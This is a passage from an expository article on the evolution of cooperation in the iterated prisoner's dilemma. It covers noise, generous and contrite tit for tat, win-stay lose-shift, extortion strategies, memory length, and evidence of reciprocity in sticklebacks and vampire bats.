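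Perception errors have the same effect on TFT as execution errors. A player that misreads cooperation as defection will defect in the next round, and its partner will respond by defecting in the round after that. A single error rate, ε, can therefore represent both kinds of error in the calculation that follows.

### The long-run average

Each round between two players has one of four outcomes, which give a player the payoff R, S, T or P. For two TFT players, the chances of each outcome depend only on the previous one, so the sequence of outcomes is a Markov chain. If each player makes the wrong move with probability ε, these chances are as follows.

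| Payoff in this round | R next | S next | T next | P next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| S | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| T | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| P | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

In the second row, the player has just received S because it cooperated while its partner defected. It now intends to defect, and its partner intends to cooperate. If neither errs, the player receives T. If only the player errs, both cooperate, and if only its partner errs, both defect.

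Now suppose that all four outcomes are equally likely in some round. The entries in each column add up to 1, so all four are equally likely in the next round too. Because errors make it possible to get from any outcome to any other, every pair of TFT players approaches this even division, however the game begins. The long-run average payoff, which Boerlijst and colleagues also give, is therefore

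(R + S + T + P)/4.

Errors reduce the long-run average payoff of two tit for tat players from 3 to 2.25 per round with Axelrod's payoffs, and from b − c to (b − c)/2 in the donation game. Two players who chose every move by tossing a coin would do equally well.

A lower error rate delays the decline in cooperation between two TFT players but does not prevent it. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that TFT's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. If each move has a probability ε of error, the chance that a TFT player cooperates with another in round n is (1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ)/2, which approaches 50% as n grows. With a 1% error rate, it is 91% in round 10, 68% in round 50 and 57% in round 100.

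Errors therefore do much less damage in short games. In the donation game with w = 0.9, which gives an average of ten rounds, a 1% error rate reduces the expected total between two TFT players from 20 to 18.3. With w = 0.99 and an average of 100 rounds, the total falls from 200 to 133.

Axelrod's tournaments had long games but no errors. Knight and colleagues reran the second one with a 1% chance of reversing each move, or about three mistakes in an average game. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65% of moves, and TFT lost first place. Borufsen's program, which can break out of alternating defections, came tenth, ahead of TFT. The winner cooperated in only 61% of rounds, compared with TFT's 70%, so a program could cope with errors in that field without being more cooperative than TFT. Knight and colleagues caution that the test is not entirely fair, because many contestants would probably have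 made their programs more forgiving if the rules had included errors.

### How much forgiveness is safe?

Two players who are taking turns defecting can stop if one of them leaves a defection unanswered. Tit for two tats leaves every isolated defection unanswered, but in Axelrod's second tournament Tester exploited this by never defecting twice in a row. Sigmund advises forgiving at random, so that no partner can predict which defections will go unpunished. Molander had already shown that adding some unconditional generosity to tit for tat can remedy its problem with noise without exposing the player to exploitation.

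Generous tit for tat (GTFT) cooperates after its partner cooperates. After a defection, it forgives with probability q and otherwise retaliates. We can find the highest safe value of q by considering a very long game with very few errors. A partner who always cooperates earns R per round. GTFT looks back only one round, as TFT does, so we need to check the same two alternatives to permanent cooperation.

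- A partner who always defects earns T when GTFT forgives and P when it does not. The average, qT + (1 − q)P, is no higher than R if q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).
- A partner who alternates earns T by defecting, then averages qR + (1 − q)S by cooperating. The two payoffs add up to no more than 2R if q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

Generous tit for tat (GTFT) can forgive up to the smaller of the two limits and still deter both kinds of defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, the limits are 1/2 and 1/3, so GTFT can forgive one defection in three. In the donation game, both limits equal 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 when b = 3 and c = 1.

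Shorter games lower the limit on generosity. In the donation game, defecting saves c now and reduces the expected benefit in the next round by wb(1 − q). The limit on q is therefore 1 − c/(wb), which is 63% when w is 0.9 and 33% when w is 0.5. It falls to zero when w is 1/3, the lowest value at which TFT can deter defectors.

A little forgiveness repairs most of the damage. Let q now be the overall chance of cooperating after a defection, whether deliberately or by mistake. In a very long game, the share of rounds in which each of two GTFT players cooperates settles at q/(q + ε). Ochea (2012), in *Evolution of Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Play under Logit Dynamics*, gives the resulting average payoff in the donation game as

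(b − c) × q/(q + ε).

TFT cooperates after a defection only by mistake, so its q equals ε and the formula again gives (b − c)/2. The next table uses b = 3, c = 1 and an error rate of 1%. The last column gives the share of the population a strategy needs before it starts to spread, when the rest play ALLD and players meet at random.

| Chance of cooperating after a defection | Average against its own kind | ALLD's average against it | Share needed to spread among ALLD |
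|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (TFT) | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1% |
| 10% | 1.82 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 33% | 1.94 | 1.01 | 26% |
| 65% | 1.97 | 1.95 | 97% |
| 90% | 1.98 | 2.69 | Cannot spread |

Raising q from 1% to 10% recovers more than four-fifths of the loss. Raising it from 33% to 65% adds only 0.03 to the average but nearly doubles what ALLD can earn. The best rule for a group that expects to meet defectors would therefore forgive much less often than the formula allows.

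Selection, however, can push forgiveness up to the limit. Suppose a mutant enters a population with forgiveness q and cooperates in a share s of its rounds. Its average payoff is

bq + [b(1 − ε − q) − c]s.

When the expression in square brackets is positive, mutants that cooperate more do better. It equals 1.94 when q is 1%, so selection strongly favours forgiveness in a population of TFT players. It is only 0.02 when q is 65%. At 90% it is −0.73, so mutants that cooperate less do better.

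The same formula shows that GTFT has a weakness near the limit, where a mutant's payoff hardly depends on its strategy. At exactly 1 − c/b, and with no errors, each defection saves c but lowers the next round's expected benefit by c, so every partner earns b − c against GTFT in the long run. Boerlijst and colleagues call strategies with this property equalizers. Two equalizers are in a Nash equilibrium, but neither player loses anything by switching. GTFT at its most generous therefore does little to stop ALLC or even ALLD from drifting in.

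Forgiveness can also exceed the limit in a single step if ALLC is already present. With Ochea's payoffs, TFT and ALLC each do better than the other when rare. For the values in the table, the replicator dynamics settle at about 1% TFT and 99% ALLC, a population that defectors can easily exploit.

### From defection to generosity

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated competition between strategies with different degrees of forgiveness. Brembs (1996) describes the design in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*. Each strategy (p, q) cooperated with probability p after its partner had cooperated and with probability q after its partner had defected. ALLD is therefore (0, 0), ALLC is (1, 1) and TFT is (1, 0). Nowak and Sigmund drew 99 strategies at random and added one close to TFT, (0.99, 0.01). Each of the 100 started with 1% of the population. Games were infinitely long, each strategy's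 share grew in proportion to its payoff, and the simulation dropped strategies that became too rare.

Strategies near ALLD spread first, because the random initial population contained many players that kept cooperating with defectors. As those players disappeared, the defectors mostly met one another and earned little more than P. The strategy near TFT had survived in small numbers. It lost little to defectors and earned much more when it met its own kind, so its share grew, slowly at first and then rapidly, until the defectors were gone. A strategy close to GTFT, which forgave a defection with a probability of about one-third, then replaced TFT.

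GTFT could not have come first, as the last column of the earlier table shows. TFT needs only 1% of the population to spread among defectors, but a strategy that forgives 65% of defections needs 97%. Strict retaliation is necessary to remove the defectors, but once they are gone it harms the TFT players themselves, because most defections are then mistakes. Nowak and Sigmund compared TFT to a catalyst, which makes a reaction possible without being its end product.

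Nowak and Sigmund deliberately added the catalyst, a strategy close to TFT. A random draw of 99 strategies may contain none close enough to TFT to survive the defectors' expansion, in which case defection wins. The simulation also introduced no new strategies after the start, so it was not a test of whether GTFT would last. All the strategies responded only to the partner's last move. When Nowak and Sigmund later let players respond to their own last move as well, win-stay, lose-shift usually replaced GTFT.

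GTFT also does well against many different strategies when there are no errors. According to Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*, it had the second-highest average score in Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament, although it was only 18th in games won. When Knight and colleagues added the strategies from that tournament to Axelrod's original 63, GTFT came third with 2.82 points per round and TFT came fourth with 2.81.

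### Accepting blame

GTFT forgives deliberate defectors as readily as partners who have made a mistake. Contrite tit for tat, which Sugden proposed in 1986, avoids this by tracking whether each player is in good or bad standing. Both players start in good standing, and two rules update their standing after every round.

1. A player who cooperates is in good standing, whatever happened before.
2. A player who defects is in bad standing, unless it was in good standing before the round and its partner was in bad standing. In that case the defection counts as justified punishment.

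Contrite TFT defects only when its own standing is good and its partner's is bad. If two players both use this strategy and the second defects by mistake in round five, the game continues as follows.

| Round | First player | Second player | Standing after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | First good, second bad |
| 6 | Defects | Cooperates | Both good |
| 7 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Both good |

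Two TFT players would make the same moves in rounds five and six, but in round seven the second player would retaliate for the punishment it had just received. The second contrite player does not retaliate, because it was at fault.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each mistake reduces each player's total payoff by 2. With a 1% error rate, two contrite players therefore average about 1.96 per round, almost as much as players who forgive 65% of defections. ALLD averages 1.95 against players who forgive that often, but only about 0.05 against contrite TFT, as it does against ordinary TFT. Contrition thus gives nearly the full benefit of forgiveness without rewarding defectors when all errors are errors of execution.

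A player can't always work out the standings from a fixed number of recent moves. Boerlijst and colleagues give the example of two players who have been taking turns to defect. Only the player who defected first is at fault, and if that defection happened too long ago for a player to remember, the recent moves don't show who started. A player using contrite TFT must therefore keep track of the standings from round to round.

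For the same reason, a perception error can leave the players with different records of the game. Suppose both contrite players cooperate in round five, but one misreads the other's move as a defection.

| Round | First player | Second player | First player's record | Second player's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Second player bad | Both good |
| 6 | Defects | Cooperates | Both good | First player bad |
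| 7 | Cooperates | Defects | Second player bad | Both good |
| 8 | Defects | Cooperates | Both good | First player bad |

After one contrite player misreads the other's move, each records its own defections as justified and its partner's as unprovoked. They then take turns defecting and average (T + S)/2, as two TFT players do after a mistake. Another misreading may bring the two records back into agreement, or it may leave each player convinced that the other is at fault, and then both defect in every round. If all errors are rare errors of perception, contrite players end up dividing their time among the four outcomes as TFT players do, so with Axelrod's payoffs they also average about 2.25. GTFT recovers from either kind of error because it forgives regardless of who was at fault.

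Another weakness Sigmund mentions is that contrite TFT does not exploit ALLC. A rare ALLC player among contrite players loses only the c it could have saved by defecting after each of its partner's mistakes. With a 1% error rate and c = 1, it loses 0.01 per round. That may be too small a loss to stop ALLC from drifting upwards in a small population, which would make it easier for defectors to invade.

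In the simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues, evolution nevertheless often led to contrition. They let mutants respond to standing as well as to moves and started 100 runs from a population of ALLD. With a temptation payoff of 5.5, 79 runs ended in contrite TFT or mixtures of similar strategies. The other 21 ended in a related strategy, Remorse, or mixtures similar to it. Remorse cooperates only when its own standing is bad or both players have just cooperated. With a temptation payoff of 3.5, 71 runs ended in contrite TFT or similar mixtures. These results show that contrition can evolve from defection if players can keep track of standing. But the simulations included no perception errors, which contrite TFT cannot correct, and imposed no fitness penalty for the extra memory.

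### Generosity or contrition?

Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generous TFT and contrite TFT in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using tournaments, ecological simulations and theoretical analysis. Players in their games made random mistakes in carrying out their choices. Generous TFT was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. When the other players had adapted, contrite TFT was even better at restoring cooperation quickly.

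When a contrite player meets an ordinary TFT player, the outcome depends on who makes the mistake. If the contrite player defects by mistake, it accepts TFT's retaliation, and cooperation resumes after one round. If the TFT player defects by mistake, the contrite player punishes it, and TFT then retaliates for the punishment. The contrite player treats this as a new offence, and the two keep taking turns defecting. A contrite player can correct its own mistakes but relies on its partner to correct the partner's. A generous player can end this alternation no matter who started it, so it does better among partners that are not contrite.

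In a later simulation, Gevers and Yorke-Smith found that harsher environments encouraged more generosity in response to noise, but that contrition did better when mistakes were more likely or potential defectors more numerous. Contrition also does better against defectors in the donation game, where a player who forgives 65% of defections loses about 0.62 per round to ALLD, while a contrite player loses almost nothing.

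## Win-stay, lose-shift and strategies with longer memory

TFT and GTFT respond only to the partner's last move. A player that also considers its own last move can respond differently to mutual defection and to being exploited. Contrite tit for tat does this by tracking standing, but a single misread move can leave the two players with conflicting records. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) uses its last payoff instead of standing. It repeats its last move after a high payoff (T or R) and changes it after a low one (P or S).

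### Four probabilities

WSLS is a memory-one strategy, which means its chance of cooperating depends only on what both players did in the last round. That round gave the player one of four payoffs (R, S, T or P), so a first move and four probabilities, one for each payoff, describe any such strategy.

| Strategy | After R | After S | After T | After P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
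| ALLC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TFT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GTFT | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WSLS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, point out that WSLS is the only memory-one strategy that keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation, defects after being exploited, and returns to cooperation with its own kind after at most one round of mutual defection. The first two requirements set the probability of cooperating to 1 after R and 0 after S. The third sets the other two probabilities. If one of two such players defects by mistake, its partner defects in the next round. The player at fault must defect again too, because if it cooperated, the two would start taking turns to defect, as TFT players do. The probability after T must therefore be 0. Both players have now defected and must both cooperate next, so the probability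 after P must be 1.

| Round | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake |
| 6 | Defects | Defects |
| 7 | Cooperates | Cooperates |

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each mistake between two WSLS players lowers each player's total payoff by an average of 3. With a 1% error rate, they each average 1.94 per round, nearly as much as contrite players. WSLS also recovers from perception errors. If the first player misreads cooperation as defection in round five, only that player defects in round six, both defect in round seven, and both cooperate in round eight.

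WSLS also exploits ALLC. When a WSLS player defects by mistake against ALLC, it gets T and so defects again. It keeps defecting until either player makes another mistake, which switches the WSLS player back to cooperating. Over a long game it therefore defects in about half the rounds. An ALLC player in a WSLS population averages 0.5 per round, while the WSLS players average almost 2 with one another, so selection removes ALLC, which could otherwise become more common by drift. This protection depends on mistakes. With a 1% error rate, a pair makes one mistake every 50 rounds on average, so in short games ALLC loses much less.

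The weakness of WSLS is its response to mutual defection. Against ALLD it cooperates and gets S, defects and gets P, and then cooperates again. ALLD averages (T + P)/2, so WSLS can resist it in a long game only if

R > (T + P)/2, which in the donation game simplifies to b > 2c.

With Axelrod's payoffs, ALLD alternates between 5 and 1 against WSLS, so it averages 3, the same as WSLS earns against itself. Mistakes give ALLD the advantage. At a 1% error rate, ALLD averages 2.985 against WSLS, while two WSLS players average 2.951. When the game may end after any round, ALLD does better even without mistakes, because it earns T first. In the donation game, WSLS then resists ALLD only if w(b − c) > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, w must exceed 1/2, whereas TFT can resist defectors when w is at least 1/3.

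### When does WSLS displace defection?

WSLS became prominent in 1993, when Nowak and Sigmund simulated competition among probabilistic memory-one strategies. According to *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007), these simulations indicated that WSLS outcompetes TFT in most cases. But WSLS has trouble spreading among defectors when it is rare. A lone WSLS player among them averages −c/2, and WSLS begins to spread only when its share of the population exceeds c/(b − c), which is one half when b = 3c.

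Imhof and colleagues calculated which strategy prevails in a large population when players occasionally make mistakes. In their model, one individual reproduces at each step, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random individual. Mutation is so rare that almost everyone uses the same strategy most of the time. The outcome depends on which strategies mutation can introduce.

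| Available strategies | Strategy that prevails |
|---|---|
| ALLD and TFT | TFT |
| ALLC, ALLD and TFT | ALLD |
| ALLC, ALLD and WSLS | WSLS if b > 3c, otherwise ALLD |
| ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS | WSLS if b > 2c, otherwise ALLD |

The limit of 3c applies when the game has only a small effect on fitness, and it rises to about 3.6c when the effect is strong. Without TFT, WSLS must overcome ALLD directly, so it needs to be the better strategy in a population divided equally between the two. With TFT present, WSLS only needs to resist ALLD once WSLS is common, because TFT removes the defectors first. TFT never prevails when ALLC is available, but it lowers the benefit that WSLS needs.

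In smaller populations TFT makes less difference. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, considers 100 players with b = 2.5c. With ALLC, ALLD and WSLS available, the population consists of defectors 80% of the time. Adding TFT raises the share of WSLS to 50%.

GTFT can succeed when cooperation is not profitable enough for WSLS to do well. Imhof and colleagues computed results for 10,000 players with c = 1. At b = 1.5, the population spent 97% of its time at ALLD when only the original four strategies were available. When they added a version of GTFT that forgives one defection in ten, ALLD's share fell to 36% and GTFT's was 63%. At b = 2.5, the population spent 94% of its time at WSLS even with GTFT available.

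### Do mistakes select for efficient cooperation?

In 1990, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin gave a more general reason to expect strategies like WSLS. They argued that mistakes destabilize inefficient strategies, meaning those whose users earn less with each other than they could. Their argument, which Norman (2006) summarizes in *Learning to Forgive*, applies to infinitely long games between players who compare average payoffs per round and use strategies of limited complexity.

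1. If players sometimes make mistakes, every possible history of play eventually occurs, including the one after which users of the common strategy do worst.
2. A mutant can behave exactly like the common type until that history occurs, and then make an unexpected move as a signal.
3. If its partner gives the same signal, the two cooperate from then on. Otherwise the mutant goes back to the common strategy.
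4. The signal costs the mutant nothing on average, because its partner cannot respond with anything worse than what it was already getting. So the mutant does as well as the common type against the common type, and better against its own kind.

Two Grim players, for example, defect for ever after one mistake, so a mutant that then tries cooperating has nothing further to lose. Such a mutant fails against WSLS, because two WSLS players return to cooperation after any history and a mutant cannot improve on that. Imhof and colleagues report that WSLS is evolutionarily stable in Fudenberg and Maskin's sense and TFT is not.

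This differs from Boyd's result that ALLD and Grim can be stable when players make mistakes because the games differ in length. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, such mutants must make up about 5.6% of the population to spread among defectors when w is 0.9, but only about 0.5% when w is 0.99. This threshold approaches zero as w approaches 1, so even the rarest mutants can spread in Fudenberg and Maskin's infinitely long games.

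Not all simulations support the idea that mistakes help cooperation. In *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, Ioannou (2013) simulated the evolution of simple machines that made both execution and perception errors. As errors became more frequent, the machines became simpler and less cooperative, and above a certain error rate they all became ALLD. Perception errors did more harm than execution errors. However, Ioannou used Axelrod's payoffs, under which WSLS has no advantage over ALLD, so this was a difficult test for cooperation. Moreover, Fudenberg and Maskin's main argument was about mistakes so rare that they hardly affect payoffs.

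### Extortion

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012) that a player with a memory-one strategy can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. Theorists had thought this impossible. Press and Dyson named such strategies "zero-determinant" after a step in their proof. Some of them are extortionate, meaning they guarantee that the player's gain over P is a fixed multiple of its partner's.

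For Axelrod's payoffs and a multiple of three, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after R, 1/2 after S, 7/26 after T and 0 after P. The table compares its average payoff with its partner's.

| Partner | Extortioner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| ALLC | 3.73 | 1.91 |

In every row, the extortioner's score exceeds 1 by three times as much as its partner's does. The partner can raise its own score only by cooperating more, which raises the extortioner's score by three times as much.

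A proof by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, avoids determinants. Consider how much the extortioner's chance of cooperating changes from one round to the next. After R it has just cooperated and will cooperate again with probability 11/13, so the change is −4/26. After S, T and P the changes are −13/26, +7/26 and 0. Each of these equals

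(extortioner's payoff − 1)/26 − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1)/26.

After T, for example, the payoffs are 5 and 0, so the expression equals 4/26 + 3/26 = 7/26. Over a long game the changes must average zero, because a probability cannot keep rising or falling. So the average of the expression is also zero, and the extortioner's average gain is three times its partner's.

In numerical experiments, Press and Dyson let a partner improve its own score in small steps against a fixed extortioner. The partner always ended up giving the extortioner its maximum score. But in an evolving population, a successful extortioner becomes common and meets other extortioners. Each one's gain must then be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so both earn P.

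Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortioners tie with ALLD and lose to WSLS except in very small populations. In simulations with all memory-one strategies, evolution favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer. In larger populations extortioners could still help cooperation evolve, much as TFT does, because they can replace ALLD by drift and WSLS can then replace them. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) also concluded that these strategies are not evolutionarily stable unless their users can recognize each other and so avoid extorting their own kind.

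Extortion is more successful between two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes inside them, because extortioners then never meet each other. The extorting population must also evolve more slowly than the other. Otherwise, once its partners always cooperate, its members will switch to ALLD, which earns even more against them. In a simulation by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund in which the microbes evolved faster, the hosts eventually took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation.

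Other zero-determinant strategies are generous. If cooperation breaks down, a generous player's payoff falls further below R than its partner's does. With a multiple of three, the generous player falls 0.6 short of R when its partner falls 0.2 short. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity*, found that evolving populations spend a disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies.

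### Partners and rivals

Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak use the results on extortion to divide most of the well-known strategies into two classes. A partner strategy earns R with a fully cooperative player, and otherwise keeps the other player's payoff below R. A rival strategy never earns less than its opponent. TFT, GTFT, WSLS and Grim are partners if b is large enough and games are long enough, while ALLD and the extortioners are rivals. ALLC and tit for two tats are neither, because an opponent can exploit them.

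No strategy can be both a partner and a rival in a game that may end after any round. A partner must never defect first, or it would not earn R with its own kind. A rival must never be the first to cooperate, because an opponent that defects would get ahead, so two rivals defect throughout. TFT can be both only in an infinitely long game, where the first round does not affect the average payoff.

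Population size influences whether partners or rivals evolve. Consider the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, in a population with one defector and the rest TFT players. If the population has two members, the defector gets 3 and the TFT player gets −1, so the defector, a rival, does better. If it has three, the two TFT players average 9.5 because they also play each other, while the defector still averages 3. In simulations by Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, partners did best in large populations with high benefits and rare errors, and rivals did best in small populations or short games.

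### Does longer memory help?

Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives no advantage against a given memory-one opponent. Suppose one player remembers only the last round and the other remembers the last hundred. The first player responds only to the last outcome, so the scores depend only on the second player's average rate of cooperation after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. A memory-one player that cooperated with those probabilities would get the same score.

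But the averages differ between opponents, so a single memory-one strategy cannot usually replace a longer-memory strategy against all of them. In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) found that optimized strategies with longer memory can do better than memory-one strategies against several opponents.

Longer memory can also make cooperation stable at lower benefits. WSLS responds to a defection with only one round of punishment. Consider a player that cooperates only if both players made the same move as each other in every one of the last k rounds. WSLS is the case k = 1. After a mistaken defection, two such players defect for k rounds and then return to cooperation. A deliberate defection saves c and loses b − c in each of these k rounds, so in a long game it does not pay if

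k(b − c) > c, which simplifies to b/c > (k + 1)/k.

The required ratio falls from 2 for one round of memory to 1.5 for two and 1.2 for five. With Axelrod's payoffs, two rounds are enough to break the tie with ALLD, which now averages (5 + 1 + 1)/3, or 2.33. However, mistakes reduce payoffs more when memory is longer. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 1% error rate, two players with k = 2 average about 1.90, compared with 1.94 for k = 1.

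It is harder to tell whether such strategies would evolve. A strategy that remembers n rounds needs 4ⁿ probabilities, or 16 for two rounds and 64 for three. Even if every probability is 0 or 1, there are 65,536 strategies with two rounds of memory and about 18 billion billion with three. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) proved that partner strategies exist for every memory length. In its simulations with one, two and three rounds of memory, evolution strongly favoured partner strategies. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) developed a measure of how much a strategy contributes to cooperation in a population, and found that strategies with long memory promote cooperation more effectively than those with short memory.

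### Why cooperation comes and goes

Even when stable cooperative strategies exist, many simulated populations alternate between long periods of cooperation and defection. In a typical cycle, a strategy close to TFT eliminates the defectors, more forgiving strategies replace it, and drift towards ALLC then allows defectors to invade again.

WSLS can interrupt this cycle by preventing ALLC from spreading, but only if b is high enough. Chance can also undo cooperation in a small population. Sigmund gives a formula for the probability that one mutant's descendants eventually take over a population of M individuals. If r is the mutant's fitness relative to everyone else's, this probability is

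(1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/rᴹ).

A mutant with a 1% disadvantage has about a 0.6% chance of taking over a population of 100, not much less than the 1% chance for a neutral mutant. In a population of 1,000, its chance is about one in 2.3 million. So a slightly worse strategy can replace a good one in a small population, but almost never in a large one.

Each period of defection lasts until mutation produces a suitable reciprocal strategy, so a low mutation rate prolongs it. Most earlier studies used small populations with rare mutations, and many concluded that cooperation evolves only when b is much larger than c.

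### Large populations with frequent mutations

In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (August 2026), Nowak reported that these cycles largely disappear under other conditions. He simulated populations of up to 100,000 players. In each generation, every individual picks one partner at random for an infinitely repeated game, and others may pick it too. Each individual then either adopts a random new strategy, with a probability equal to the mutation rate, or compares its payoff with that of a random individual. The higher the other's payoff, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy.

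Payoffs remained low in many prisoner's dilemmas with 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.01%, but memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff in all of them with 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%. Nowak also studied donation games in which cooperation is barely worthwhile. When c was about 95% of b, the median payoff was 54% of the maximum with 100 players, 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. Cooperation remained high until c reached 99.7% of b, far beyond the point at which WSLS alone can resist ALLD.

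Frequent mutation shortens periods of defection in populations of any size, because retaliatory strategies appear sooner. More mutation also shortened periods of cooperation in populations of 100 players, but in populations of 500 or 1,000 it left their length unchanged or increased it. Nowak's explanation is that a large population can maintain a diverse mixture of reciprocal strategies, which slows the drift towards ALLC. With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population cooperated nearly all the time at mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%. At higher rates, mutation overwhelmed selection.

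Memory-one strategies did less well in Snowdrift games, in which the best reply is to do the opposite of one's partner. Sigmund describes two drivers whose cars are stuck in the snow. Each would like the other to clear the road, but would rather shovel alone than spend the night in the car. In Nowak's simulations, memory-one populations did not reach the maximum payoff in most of these games, while populations that remembered two rounds reached it in every type of game tested.

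The problem arises when two players do best by taking unequal roles. Suppose T = 2, S = 1.5, R = 1 and P = 0. A pair in which one player cooperates and the other defects averages 1.75 each, more than the 1 they would get from mutual cooperation. They can swap roles every round, or keep them until a mistake changes them. Nowak found that random memory-one populations tend towards keeping roles. But the defector earns more, so mutants that always defect after both players have made the same move spread. When two of these mutants meet, they both defect and get 0 until one makes a mistake. This takes up about half their time, so they average about 0.88. Players who swap roles would earn twice as much, but they cannot invade. Populations that start with role-swapping strategies keep the maximum payoff, so one round of memory is enough to sustain the best outcome but usually not enough to reach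 it. With two rounds of memory, there are many stable ways to keep or swap roles without losing payoff.

These results are consistent with García and van Veelen's proof that every equilibrium has a path out, because the proof assumes that players make no mistakes and does not determine how often populations take such a path. Nowak's players always have some chance of making a mistake, and frequent mutation keeps the population from settling on a single strategy. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak had already found in 2023 that mutation can increase cooperation in the donation game. Their simulations compared individuals by their average payoff against everyone else, which takes so much computation that they used populations of only 100 or 200. Nowak could simulate much larger populations by giving each individual only a few partners.

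The results also depend on how mutations are generated. In most of Nowak's simulations, each probability in a new strategy has a one-third chance of being almost 0 and a one-third chance of being almost 1. This bias makes strategies such as TFT and WSLS, which consist of such extreme values, much easier to find. When every value was equally likely, few games reached the maximum payoff. One argument for the bias comes from work by LaPorte and colleagues, who followed memory-one populations evolving by small steps from 6,561 starting points. About 94% ended at strategies with at least one probability of exactly 0 or 1.

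But evolution by small steps can also make cooperation less likely. Nowak cites two studies, by García and Traulsen and by Stewart and Plotkin, in which cooperation was harder to evolve when mutants resembled their parents. At a mutation rate of 1%, a population of 1,000 gets ten new strategies per generation, each unrelated to the one it replaces. People who experiment with new ways of dealing with each other might produce that much variety. Genetic mutations are less likely to, because they usually change behaviour less and occur less often.

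## Do animals and people play reciprocal strategies?

Models and simulations show which strategies could evolve, but not which ones animals and people use. To show that an animal reciprocates, researchers must show that it gives something up to help, that its partner later helps in return, and that it would stop helping a partner that did not. The last point is the hardest to test in the wild, because researchers cannot easily make one animal refuse to help another. Games with people are easier to interpret, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and the continuation probability w and records every move.

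### The best-known animal cases

Sticklebacks sometimes leave their shoal to inspect a predator. Two fish that go together share the risk, but one that hangs back can learn about the predator more safely from its partner. In 1987 Milinski tested whether a stickleback's approach depends on its companion's. He let single fish approach a live predator alongside a mirror in place of a partner. The reflection kept level with the fish when the mirror was parallel to its path, and seemed to drop back when the mirror was angled. The fish went closer to the predator when the reflection kept level, and Milinski concluded that the fish were playing tit for tat (TFT).

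However, a fish that was only trying to stay near a companion would behave the same way. The experiment also could not show how a fish responds to a partner that defects once and then cooperates, because a reflection turns back whenever the fish does. And if a fish gains from inspecting the predator whatever its partner does, inspection is not a prisoner's dilemma.

Vampire bats provide stronger evidence of reciprocity. A female that finds no blood for two nights in a row is in serious danger of starving. She begs from her roostmates, and some of them regurgitate blood for her. Gerald Wilkinson reported in 1984 that donations in the wild depended on how closely two bats were related and how often they roosted together. He also withheld food from captive, unrelated bats and found that a bat was more likely to feed a hungry one that had earlier given it blood.

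In *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?* (2003), Hammerstein objected that Wilkinson had not tested whether a bat would stop feeding a partner that refused to feed it. Wild roosts are mostly family groups, so bats may have evolved to become attached to familiar roostmates, perhaps by smell. In a captive group of unrelated bats, such attachments could lead bats to feed each other without responding to past help.

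Later experiments made kinship a less likely explanation. In 2013 Gerald Carter and Wilkinson reported on 20 captive bats that they had deprived of food one at a time over two years. The amount of food a bat had received from another was 8.5 times as important as relatedness in predicting how much it gave, and 64% of the pairs that shared food were unrelated. In 2020 Carter and colleagues reported that bats that began as strangers groomed each other more and more before they started to share blood. An animal might do this to test a new partner with small favours before risking larger ones. Growing attachment could produce the same sequence, though, so Hammerstein's question about refusals remains unanswered.

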